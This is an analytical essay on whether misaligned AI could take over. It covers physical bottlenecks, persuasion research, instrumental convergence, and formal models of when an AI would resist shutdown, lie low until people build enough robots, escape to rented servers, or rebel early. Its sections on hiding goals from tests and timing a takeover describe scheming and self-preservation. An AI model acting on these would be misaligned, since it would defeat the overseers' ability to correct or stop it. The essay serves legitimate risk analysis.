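Lee answered Karnofsky in a discussion with readers under an earlier essay at Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and argued that it still could not simply hire people and build killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee concluded that any non-state group trying to build a top-tier military would "get noticed and stopped" long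 before it threatened the world.

Lee admitted that a superintelligence might think of something he had not. Still, his objection is strong against scenarios in which an AI builds its own army. More money would not help the AI much, because spending on that scale attracts attention.

This objection is much weaker against the story Karnofsky considers most likely, in which people do most of the work themselves. They build robots because robots are profitable, and they hand control to AIs because AIs run the robots well. The chief executive who meets local officials is then a real person who wants a factory, and only the AIs have anything to hide.

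Lee accepts much of this. In the same discussion, he called it plausible that "if we put AI in charge of everything then we're in trouble" should it turn against people. He proposes not letting AI control weapons and other key infrastructure, although he allowed that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do this. He and Karnofsky agree that AIs that control enough machines would be dangerous, but they differ on whether it is better to withhold the machines or to work on the AIs' goals.

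Withholding the machines could be expensive. One reader thought Lee's proposal would cost the economy more than making AI trustworthy would. Another suggested letting repair robots work only under an on-site operator, who might supervise up to ten of them. A third replied that a ban on dexterous robots would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can tell whether a robot has human-level dexterity but can't easily tell whether it has a wireless Internet connection. Either rule would give an advantage to any company or country that broke it.

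Some people already follow instructions from software. A reader cited Amazon warehouses, where workers pack whatever the system tells them to, and Google Maps, which could send large numbers of drivers the wrong way. Lee said he had trouble seeing how anyone could use traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to take over the world. A hijacked warehouse would be useful only until somebody asked why the deliveries were wrong.

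An owner who lets an AI control a machine can usually take back control by changing a password, cutting the power or sending someone to switch the machine off by hand. The AI's real power is what it could keep if the owner tried to do that. Counting the robots that AIs operate would overstate the AIs' power as long as people could stop those robots, though by less as people removed the manual controls and the staff who knew how to use them.

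### Capability and power

The wartime scientists Lee describes did not end up ruling, because governments held the resources needed to carry out their ideas. In his Understanding AI review, he adds that neither Donald Trump nor Joe Biden became president by being an intellectual giant, and that wealth and fame matter at least as much as raw intelligence in politics.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He says that anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals has to conclude that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He also doubts that training AI to be good at tasks like coding does much to teach it the skills of a successful politician.

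Patel's own example shows why this doesn't settle the matter. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Karnofsky's argument is about a population of AIs, which would be more like Britain than like Trevithick if the AIs worked together for their own ends. A reader replied to Patel that thousands of copies, each with a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, might work together in ways nobody could prevent.

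Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by selling better or cheaper things. If he is right, resources could pass to companies run by AI without anyone being forced to give them up, and L3 does not rule that out. The human owners of those companies would gain the power at first. They would lose it only if the AIs stopped obeying and the owners could not replace them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most general version of the sceptics' answer in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think the terms "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are imprecise and conflate capability with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. In the excerpt that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use this distinction to reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people and organisations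 to stay in control, and people to spend a growing share of their work directing and controlling AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* includes a diagram comparing two views of how people might lose control, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a Substack post about the debate. On the view the paper opposes, AI more or less automatically becomes more powerful as it becomes more capable, so safety depends on keeping control of very powerful systems. On the paper's own view, a more capable AI gains power only if people give it some, so institutions, incentives and regulation can intervene earlier. A later post in the newsletter of the same name describes a long chain of causes between a more capable AI and any effect on society, and says that benefits and risks arise when people deploy it.

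The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that people will withhold power from AI. In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI will mediate most knowledge work and that most human tasks will eventually involve specifying what AI should do and controlling it. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reader on the EA Forum understood Narayanan to expect AI to take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple, but worried about having misunderstood him. A manager who approves hundreds of decisions prepared by an AI has formal control but may have little idea what would happen if the AI were trying to mislead him.

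Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold over decades, because organisations, laws and habits have to change before a new technology can spread. This is another reason to doubt a quick takeover. Slow adoption would also let people notice problems while AIs controlled little, unless misaligned AIs behaved well throughout that period.

### Three conquests with local allies

Much smaller forces have sometimes taken resources from the people who held them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses three such cases to argue that a small AI might take over the world without overwhelming technology, though he warns that he is not a historian.

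Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own capital, a city of more than 200,000 people, and ruled through him for a time. When the city rose against him, he fought his way out with heavy losses and raised a general revolt among peoples who resented Aztec rule. At the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the winning army. They later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too.

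Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him, killed him, and then governed through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He had largely succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his enemies had more cannons.

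Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain part of the Europeans' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, so he also credits better strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. For AI, he suggests that better software for military drones, missile defence, intelligence and propaganda might be enough, without any new physical technology. He also suggests a scenario in which two human factions fight and the winning side relies on AI advisers that end up as the real rulers.

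The analogy is useful against a simple version of Lee's argument because it shows that a side can start with a tiny fraction of the resources and still win by dividing its opponents. But it has several weaknesses as a guide to AI.

The conquistadors had bodies and arrived with weapons made in Europe. Another reader at Understanding AI argued that Europeans who arrived without modern tools would have needed decades to build guns from scratch. An AI on a server is closer to that second group, so it would have to obtain its equivalent of the first 500 armed men before the comparison applied. Kokotajlo also notes that Cortés and Pizarro may have received audiences with emperors only because they claimed to represent a powerful state.

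Disease is another difficulty, because smallpox spread through Mexico during the war and the Incas were already suffering from an epidemic. When readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. Afonso's campaign supports the broader claim, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in it, but Afonso wanted only ports and had more support from home.

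Kokotajlo also chose successful conquests as his examples. He answers that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he has not left out a string of failures against similar targets. But a fair estimate of how often small forces win would have to include expeditions that failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force that Cortés defeated on the coast in 1520, later took several hundred men to Florida, and only four of them survived.

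Finally, even the quick victories took a long time to secure. Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The Aztecs' neighbours also had no earlier example to warn them about what their new allies might do, whereas people who deal with an AI today have at least heard that it might betray them.

### Persuading strangers

Both the conquest analogy and Karnofsky's second route depend on winning people over, and Lee thinks an AI would be bad at this. In the discussion at Understanding AI, he wrote that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anyone in person. He thought that if a company's employees all began receiving oddly specific questions from a stranger, the company would soon tell them not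 to answer. One reader doubted this, since large organisations fall for phishing emails all the time.

Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have since tested AI against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured how much more each kind of persuader moved opinion than the neutral chat did.

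| Persuaders | Shift beyond the neutral chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement could easily have been due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

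The AI won by writing more. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters sent about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. An AI willing to lie would therefore have lost little persuasiveness in these conversations.

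In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

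These results count against Lee's view that text puts an AI at a huge disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. But the study did not test Lee's claim about trust, because the human persuaders were strangers too. The researchers say that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation and risked at most a pound, and nobody tried to persuade them to hide a server or betray an employer.

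However, an AI might not remain a stranger. *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested that systems with more human-like manners might form lasting relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that tells a leader that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him, and claims that such an AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, though not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. In the discussion below the piece, the writer adds that much of this influence would come from trust the AI had earned by doing useful work, so it might not need to be especially skilled at persuasion. That is plausible, since people already take advice from software that has been right before, and it avoids Lee's objection entirely.

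Recruiting strangers for something openly illegal is harder, even for a very persuasive speaker. Suppose, using invented rates, that one person in 1,000 would knowingly help and one in 100 would report the approach. An AI that contacted 1,000 people would get an average of one helper and ten reports, and the chance that nobody reported it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A report about one strange message might go nowhere, but contacting more people to find a helper also makes a report more likely. Concealing the purpose would help more. A reader at Understanding AI observed that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. A hired driver or electrician only has to accept that the customer is real. The AI could buy a lot of ordinary work this way, but Lee's objection applies again once the separate jobs add up to a weapons factory.

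### Humans advised by the second-best AI

People would also have AI on their side. Lee points out that nobody has to lose to a chess program, because anyone can run the same program, play its moves and win about half the time. He thinks people could resist a takeover in a similar way, since the second-best AI would be only a few months behind the best.

The physical limits discussed earlier strengthen this argument. If industry could double every year at best, a three-month lead would give an AI's owner only about 19% more factories than a rival that started with the same number, since 2^0.25 is 1.19. Even if industry doubled every four months, the owner would have only 68% more. A short lead in software would matter more in hacking, where an attacker may need only one good opening. Kokotajlo disagrees with Lee here. He thinks an AI might take over by being only slightly better than the others,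 as the conquistadors were only somewhat better equipped than their enemies.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many stories about new weapons, but answers that the AIs might join forces against people.

A small calculation shows how much coordination he needs. Let A be the resources that AIs control and H the resources that people control without them. If AIs with a share f of the AI resources stay loyal, the defenders have H + fA and the attackers have (1 − f)A. The defenders have more whenever

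f > (A − H) / 2A

If AIs control as many resources as people do, any loyal AIs give the defenders the advantage. If AIs control twice as much, the loyal share must be above a quarter, and if they control ten times as much, above 45%, but it never needs to exceed half. So while people still hold a large part of the world's resources, a takeover that depends on having more resources requires most AIs to join in. The smaller side sometimes wins, as the Spanish did in Mexico, but only by getting others to fight for it.

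Karnofsky's reply therefore has to assume that most AIs end up with goals that conflict with people's, which could happen if rival companies used similar training methods with similar flaws. It also has to assume that these AIs prefer each other to humans. This doesn't follow from the first assumption, because two AIs that want different things are also rivals, and one might do better by exposing the other and accepting whatever reward people offered. Karnofsky leaves the details of coordination to a footnote, where he says that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other. This doesn't explain why an AI would keep a promise to divide the world once it was strong enough to break it.

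Kokotajlo expects AIs to be able to conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other, because the Spanish conquered much of the Americas while fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against his fellow conquerors. But Kokotajlo adds that the Spanish were presumably united in the ways that mattered. They shared a language, a king and an interest in ruling the people around them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also shared a maker and had nearly the same task.

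Lee's defence also requires people to know which of their AIs are loyal. A chess player can check an adviser's moves by seeing who wins, but a general or a president may get only one such test. An adviser that secretly favoured the other side could do more harm than having no adviser.

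## Why an AI with misaligned goals might wait, and what waiting costs

Whether an AI adviser would betray the people it advises depends on its goals, but those goals don't change how fast concrete can be poured or a chemical reaction can run. An AI that wants to overthrow humanity therefore faces the same physical bottlenecks as one that wants to help, though its goals affect what it does while they last. Suppose two equally skilled AIs run factories for the same company, and each finds a flaw that would let it lock the owner out of the machines. A loyal AI reports the flaw, while a disloyal one keeps quiet and continues to work well, and every factory the owner builds after that adds to what it could seize. A thousand copies with the same disloyal goal might all keep the secret without discussing it.

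Only some misaligned goals would lead an AI to wait. An AI that wanted to prolong its current conversation would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to wait ten years. Karnofsky's reply depends on AIs having goals that extend years ahead and expecting to get more by taking over than by behaving well.

### Why power helps with many different goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with harmless goals may still do harm. He thought that any sufficiently advanced AI would have certain drives, such as a drive to improve itself, unless its makers counteracted them. Philosophers now use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that some intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, help with a wide variety of final goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI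 that only wants to prove mathematical theorems. It has a reason to want money because it could spend it on research assistants, or on computers to search for proofs. An AI that only wanted to do nothing would have no such reason, so the claim does not cover every goal.

*The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, extends the idea to people who get in the way. If an AI wants to move a ball up a hill, a person who blocks the path is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Rewriting the AI's goal is also an obstacle, because an AI that no longer cares about the ball won't push it, and so is switching the AI off. To resist either, the AI needs only a goal and enough skill to see what threatens that goal, not a survival instinct. MIRI compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win,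 not because it hates anyone.

The argument also assumes that a very capable AI could have goals people would find strange or worthless. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, meaning skill at finding the means to an end. According to Bales and colleagues, the philosophers Müller and Cannon accept this for this narrow kind of intelligence. But they think an AI would need a richer kind to threaten humanity, one that includes the ability to reflect on its goals and drop the senseless ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without ever reflecting on their goals in this way, which seems right.

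They say training can produce unintended goals in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. An AI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Developers may also reward the right thing, but the AI learns a habit that no longer makes sense when its circumstances change. One AI learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Neither AI tried to gain power over anyone. The examples are good evidence that developers get goals wrong, but they don't show that the wrong goals will be dangerous.

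### LeCun's objection and the coffee robot

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks these fears rest on a mistake about where the wish to dominate comes from. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in the evolution of violent primates. They say intelligence helps an animal achieve its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador argue that AI systems have no survival instinct, because they did not evolve by natural selection, and can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun repeated the argument at a conference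 in India in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that machines will want to dominate only if people hardwire the desire into them, and that people won't.

This argument is a good answer to films about vengeful robots, but instrumental convergence doesn't rely on instincts. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, made this point to LeCun in a public exchange after the 2019 article. He described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off on the way. If the robot has a button that disables the person, pressing it is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee.

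LeCun replied that the robot would no longer have a reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only incompetent designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. Even then, he thought, physics would limit the machine, and its size and needs would leave it open to attack.

LeCun's point about the coffee is strong because it shows that an AI with a goal it can complete has only a brief reason to resist. His point about safeguards assumes that developers know how to install them. MIRI denies this, and even Lee, who shares LeCun's doubts about takeover, thinks that developers can't make AI models predictably follow instructions. The example of elephants shows that a mind can be clever without wanting to rule, but it doesn't show which kind of mind a training program will produce.

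Philosophers have raised narrower objections, and Bales and colleagues collect several of them. J. Dmitri Gallow examined the supposedly universal subgoals one at a time and concluded that some plausibly help with most goals and others do not. But he assumed that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Ben Goertzel points out that human intentions and training data will shape what AIs want instead, so a theorem about most possible goals may be true but irrelevant. Eric Drexler thinks developers can build very advanced AI that doesn't pursue goals in the relevant sense at all. But Joseph Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are better at complicated jobs, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them without anyone intending it.

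Commercial incentives support Carlsmith's argument, since customers want AIs that keep working on a long job when something goes wrong. But Goertzel's point seems to me harder to answer, and neither side has much evidence about which goals training will produce. The worry may also depend on how capable the AI is. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes seriously the fear that training will leave AIs with a tangle of alien drives, but finds it less worrying in AIs of intermediate ability. Karnofsky's AIs, with ordinary human skills, would be closer to that level than to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

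### How much the future has to matter

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice facing an AI that people might switch off. The AI earns a reward r in every period that it keeps running, and in each period people shut it down with probability p. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about the future. At γ = 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99% of the same reward now. If the AI never rebels, the total it can expect is

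r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control immediately, it pays a one-time cost C, misses one period's reward and is then safe for good. Its total is

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the first total is about 50r and the second is 99r − C. Rebelling is therefore better unless C exceeds about 49r.

The result depends heavily on γ. If rebellion costs nothing, so that C = 0, setting the two totals equal shows that the AI gains by rebelling only when

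γ > 1 / (1 + √p)

For p = 0.01, the threshold is 0.909. An AI with γ = 0.9 would leave its off switch alone even if it were certain to win and would lose nothing in the conflict, because it values one reward now more than being safe from shutdown later. A badly misaligned AI can therefore be harmless in this respect if it is short-sighted enough.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face appear to have had a short-sighted goal of this kind, since an agent that wants to pass a test has no reason to stay hidden for years.

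MIRI expects the horizon to lengthen. It argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since both require overcoming obstacle after obstacle without losing interest, and companies want AIs that can do this. That is plausible for projects that last weeks or months. But Karnofsky's patient AIs must care who runs the world in 20 years, and an AI could care about finishing a six-month project without caring about that.

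### When a takeover is worth the gamble

Saklakov assumes that a rebellion always succeeds, which sets aside the question of whether physical limits could make it fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that could plausibly threaten humanity but can't be confident of winning. He argues that such AIs are less dangerous than Omohundro's analysis suggests because they are less likely to succeed and therefore have less reason to try.

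Shulman compares what the AI expects from cooperation with what it expects from aggression, counting both success and failure. Let q be its chance of success, V the value to the AI of winning, F the value of failing and K the value of cooperating. It gains by trying when

qV + (1 − q)F > K

or, rearranged, when q > (K − F) / (V − F).

The AI's goals determine how large K is compared with V. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cooperative AI gets 1% of the resources it would control after a takeover, and that a failed takeover leaves it with nothing.

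| How the AI values resources | Value of a 1% share, compared with winning | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is worth the same | 1% | above 1% |
| Four times the resources are worth twice as much | 10% | above 10% |
| A 1% share is all it wants | 100% | a takeover gains it nothing |

An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would gamble on a takeover even at terrible odds, while one that was easily satisfied wouldn't try. Shulman therefore recommends that, if nobody can make reliably safe AIs, developers at least aim for AIs whose demands people can easily meet. He also recommends that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI would gain from cooperation and what it would gain from aggression.

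Most of the difficulty is in making the promise of payment credible, because an AI that gives up its chance of winning has to believe that people will keep paying it once it is no longer a threat.

Physical limits affect this calculation through q, the chance of success. If a shortage of robots and power stations holds q to 5%, an AI in the second row of the table has no reason to attempt a takeover. The limits the sceptic cites as reducing an AI's ability to take over therefore also reduce its motive to try. Lee could make this point but doesn't.

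Other writers reach similar conclusions without the algebra. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) includes the objection that disempowering humanity has expected drawbacks as well as benefits for most goals, and that an AI might find a more direct way to get what it wants than seeking power. The paper still takes the argument for takeover seriously, and says that settling the matter would need extensive empirical evidence. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, quoted by The Debrief, says that conflict becomes rational for AIs when they control enough resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage people have from designing AIs they can shut down.

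*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that species and human groups with conflicting aims have very often settled into arrangements that are not catastrophic for either side, and that there is no reason to expect anything different between humans and AI. MIRI answers that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, but only while the stronger side gains more from trading than from taking over. It gives the example of horses, most of which people stopped needing once they had cars, and the surplus was turned into glue.

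Unlike horses, which never had the power to hurt their owners by refusing to work, people have that power over AI as long as it depends on their labour. That power would weaken as AI became more self-sufficient. In Shulman's terms, K would fall because people would have less to offer, and q would rise because AIs would control more machines, so an AI that had good reason to cooperate this year could have good reason to rebel in fifteen years.

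### Letting people do the building

A patient AI can exploit that change. Suppose that a takeover needs 20 million robots and hardly any exist. The AI could try to build them in secret, which would probably get it caught, as Lee argues. Or it could do good work for companies that are building robots anyway and wait until people have paid for enough of them. A ten-year physical bottleneck stops the first plan but only delays the second.

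On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population on the verge of civil war or revolution. People who hate their government usually hold back because they would lose, and act only when they see a chance to band together and win. He suggests that AIs might help people build large numbers of robots with hidden back doors that would let the AIs take control later, and that some of those people would not know what they were helping with. The longest wait would be for the stage Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence, when machines run production better without people and every army depends on machines.

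The comparison with a discontented population helps explain why a long quiet period wouldn't prove that AIs were content, but it is less helpful in explaining how they would get through that period. A discontented population lives in the same country for generations, passes its grievances on to its children and can talk in private, and its rulers can't replace it. AI models run on computers owned by other people, who can read much of what the models write and will probably retire them within months. Rebels also often misjudge when to act, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

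MIRI thinks lying low is such an obvious plan that even rather unintelligent people manage it, so a superintelligence certainly could. It also thinks behavioural tests can't catch an AI that is doing this, because an AI that can't take over during a test is in a different position from one that can. In the same way, watching a candidate use power in a board game wouldn't show whether they would abuse real power.

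As evidence that AIs can hide things, MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions, and the model kept them secret under evaluation. The experiment shows that training can give a model a secret and the ability to keep it, but not that a model would acquire such a secret without anyone intending it.

On MIRI's argument, bad behaviour shows that an AI is misaligned and good behaviour shows that it might be hiding its goals, so no behaviour can reassure anybody. The argument could still be right, because a careful misaligned AI would behave like an aligned one. But the case for expecting hidden goals has to come from something other than behaviour, such as an understanding of how training forms goals or a way of reading them inside the model.

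### What each year of waiting costs

Waiting improves the AI's chance of winning, but people may discover what it wants in the meantime, switch it off or replace it with a model that wants something else. Suppose that these events together happen at a constant yearly rate h. The chance that the AI lasts T years with its goals intact is

e^(−hT)

At h = 0.2, the plan lasts five years on average before something ends it, and the chance of it ending in any one year is about 18%. The AI has a 55% chance of lasting three years and a 14% chance of lasting ten. The rates in this table are invented, since nobody has measured h.

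| Yearly rate h | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

A bottleneck that only delays a takeover still helps the sceptic's case, because it protects people if they have some chance each year of catching the AI. At h = 0.2, stretching the delay from three years to ten cuts the AI's chance of going uncaught to about a quarter of what it was. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. At the same h, an AI that had to wait 50 years would have about one chance in 22,000 of going uncaught.

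However, the bottleneck protects people only if they use the time it gives them to check the model. If nobody checks or replaces the model, h is zero and the AI can wait indefinitely.

The formula is too optimistic when people don't know h, because an AI that is hard to catch this year will probably be hard to catch next year too. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. Using the average rate, 0.275, gives the AI a 6% chance of lasting ten years. The correct figure is 31%, the average of a 61% chance at the lower rate and a 0.7% chance at the higher one. Most of the danger comes from the case in which people are bad at catching AIs and don't realise it.

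Several hidden AIs would also have better prospects than one. If five each had an independent 14% chance of lasting ten years, the chance that at least one did would be about 52%. But their chances would hardly be independent, because people who found one would surely search harder for the others.

### Acting early at bad odds

An AI that expects people to catch it might not wait at all. Saklakov finds that the AI in his model should rebel immediately or never, because nothing in the model improves with time. But if an AI's chance of success grows over time, waiting can be its best choice.

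This example uses Saklakov's formulas with γ = 0.99 and no cost of rebellion, and assumes that a failed rebellion ends in shutdown. The AI has a 20% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance after 20 periods. These numbers are again invented. The table gives the AI's expected total reward in units of r.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Never rebel | Rebel now | Wait 20 periods, then rebel |
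|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 76 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 38 |
| 10% | 9 | 20 | 17 |

When the risk of shutdown is 1% or 5% per period, the AI does best by waiting. At 10%, it does best by rebelling now, although it will probably lose. The overall chance of a successful takeover is about 74% when the risk is 1%, 32% when it is 5%, and 20% when it is 10%, so people are much safer from takeover under the strictest policy. But that policy also guarantees an early attempt, which could do a lot of damage even if it failed. Shulman's approach could delay the attempt, but preventing it altogether would take very generous terms. In the bottom row, if cooperation were worth 20 to the AI instead of 9, the AI would do best to wait 20 periods and then rebel. To keep it from ever rebelling, cooperation would have to be worth more than about 89, the value to the AI of rebelling at that later point.

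Rival AIs, like strict owners, can push an AI to act early. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. The longer one prepares, the likelier the other is to move first, so it may act at poor odds because it expects worse odds later. In one of his scenarios, called the wars of the desperate AIs, many flawed systems turn on people for this reason and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. He coined the term *major strategic advantage* for enough power to cause at least ten million deaths but not to rule the world. Some of these AIs might not want to rule it, only to gain more freedom of action and protection against stronger AIs.

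Lee hopes that people will have the second-best AI on their side. If that AI is also misaligned, the best AI has less reason to wait. There would be more takeover attempts, and they would come earlier and be less likely to succeed. That is better than a single well-prepared attempt if failed attempts do limited damage, but those that use engineered diseases might do more.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that might be shut down or rewritten at any moment "urgently wants to be somewhere else". Escape would be a compromise between waiting and attacking. The developer couldn't retrain a copy running on rented servers, so the copy's h might be lower. But someone might detect the escape, and the copy would stay the same while the developer went on building better models.

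### Whether goals would outlast the model

AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so a ten-year plan would have to pass through many models. Suppose a company replaces its model every six months, and each new model has a 90% chance of having the same misaligned goal as the last. The goal then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of lasting three years and a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of lasting ten. These are close to the figures for h = 0.2, even if nobody is looking for traitors. If that 90% were 99%, the goal would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years.

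Much therefore depends on how alike successive models are. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, considers the possibility that later models have similar values by default. If a company trains its models on similar data in similar ways, the same flaw might produce the same goal every time. An AI could then work for a future model's takeover without having to pass anything on. But the study also notes that different kinds of training may shape motives strongly, so AIs could differ from each other more than people do.

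If goals do differ by default, an AI that wanted its successors to carry on its plan would have to interfere with how developers trained them. That would be difficult and give people another chance to catch it. An AI might even prefer that nobody built a successor. According to Bales and colleagues, Peter Salib argues that an AI may see self-improvement as a risk because it may be unable to control the goals of an improved version of itself. That removes self-improvement from Omohundro's list of drives, at least for AIs that haven't solved the alignment problem themselves. It also complicates the usual story that misaligned AIs would eagerly help build their own replacements.

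An AI would avoid the problem if it wanted AIs in general to take over, whatever they then did with the world. *Scheming AIs* includes this case. Such an AI could hide its aims and help a future takeover without assuming anything about its successors' goals. This seems a strange goal for training to produce, but training has also produced agents that collect shields where there are no monsters.

Karnofsky's comparison with a population in revolt treats all AIs as one lasting group. If most AIs last less than a year and their goals vary, there may be no AI or group of AIs able to wait. A misaligned model would then have to choose between gambling before its retirement and giving up, and Shulman's calculation would apply with q at its present level. Frequent replacement makes long conspiracies less likely, but each time developers make a new model, they might produce one that prefers to gamble.

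### Warning signs

Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs of a takeover, such as scattered incidents in which AIs get caught trying to steal, lie or break into systems, but he doesn't expect these to make the world stop using AI. He doubts that people would stop a takeover in time, because people in civil wars and revolutions start fighting quite quickly once they see an opportunity. That is true of the revolutions that happened, but governments have also put down a great many revolts early because informers or small riots gave them notice, and those revolts get less attention.

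MIRI is more pessimistic because it doesn't think recognising a dangerous AI is enough. A cautious developer may halt its project, but others will continue, and shutting AI down becomes more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it. MIRI therefore wants governments to build an "off switch" in advance. They would track the relevant chips, restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on who could order a halt. MIRI also warns that the first AIs to attempt deception will be bad at it, which may lead people to think AI deception is nothing to worry about.

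The Hugging Face incident supports Karnofsky's guess, since OpenAI had noticed a problem beforehand and the attack still happened. It is much weaker evidence about patient AIs, because any AI that was waiting undetected would not have appeared in the record.

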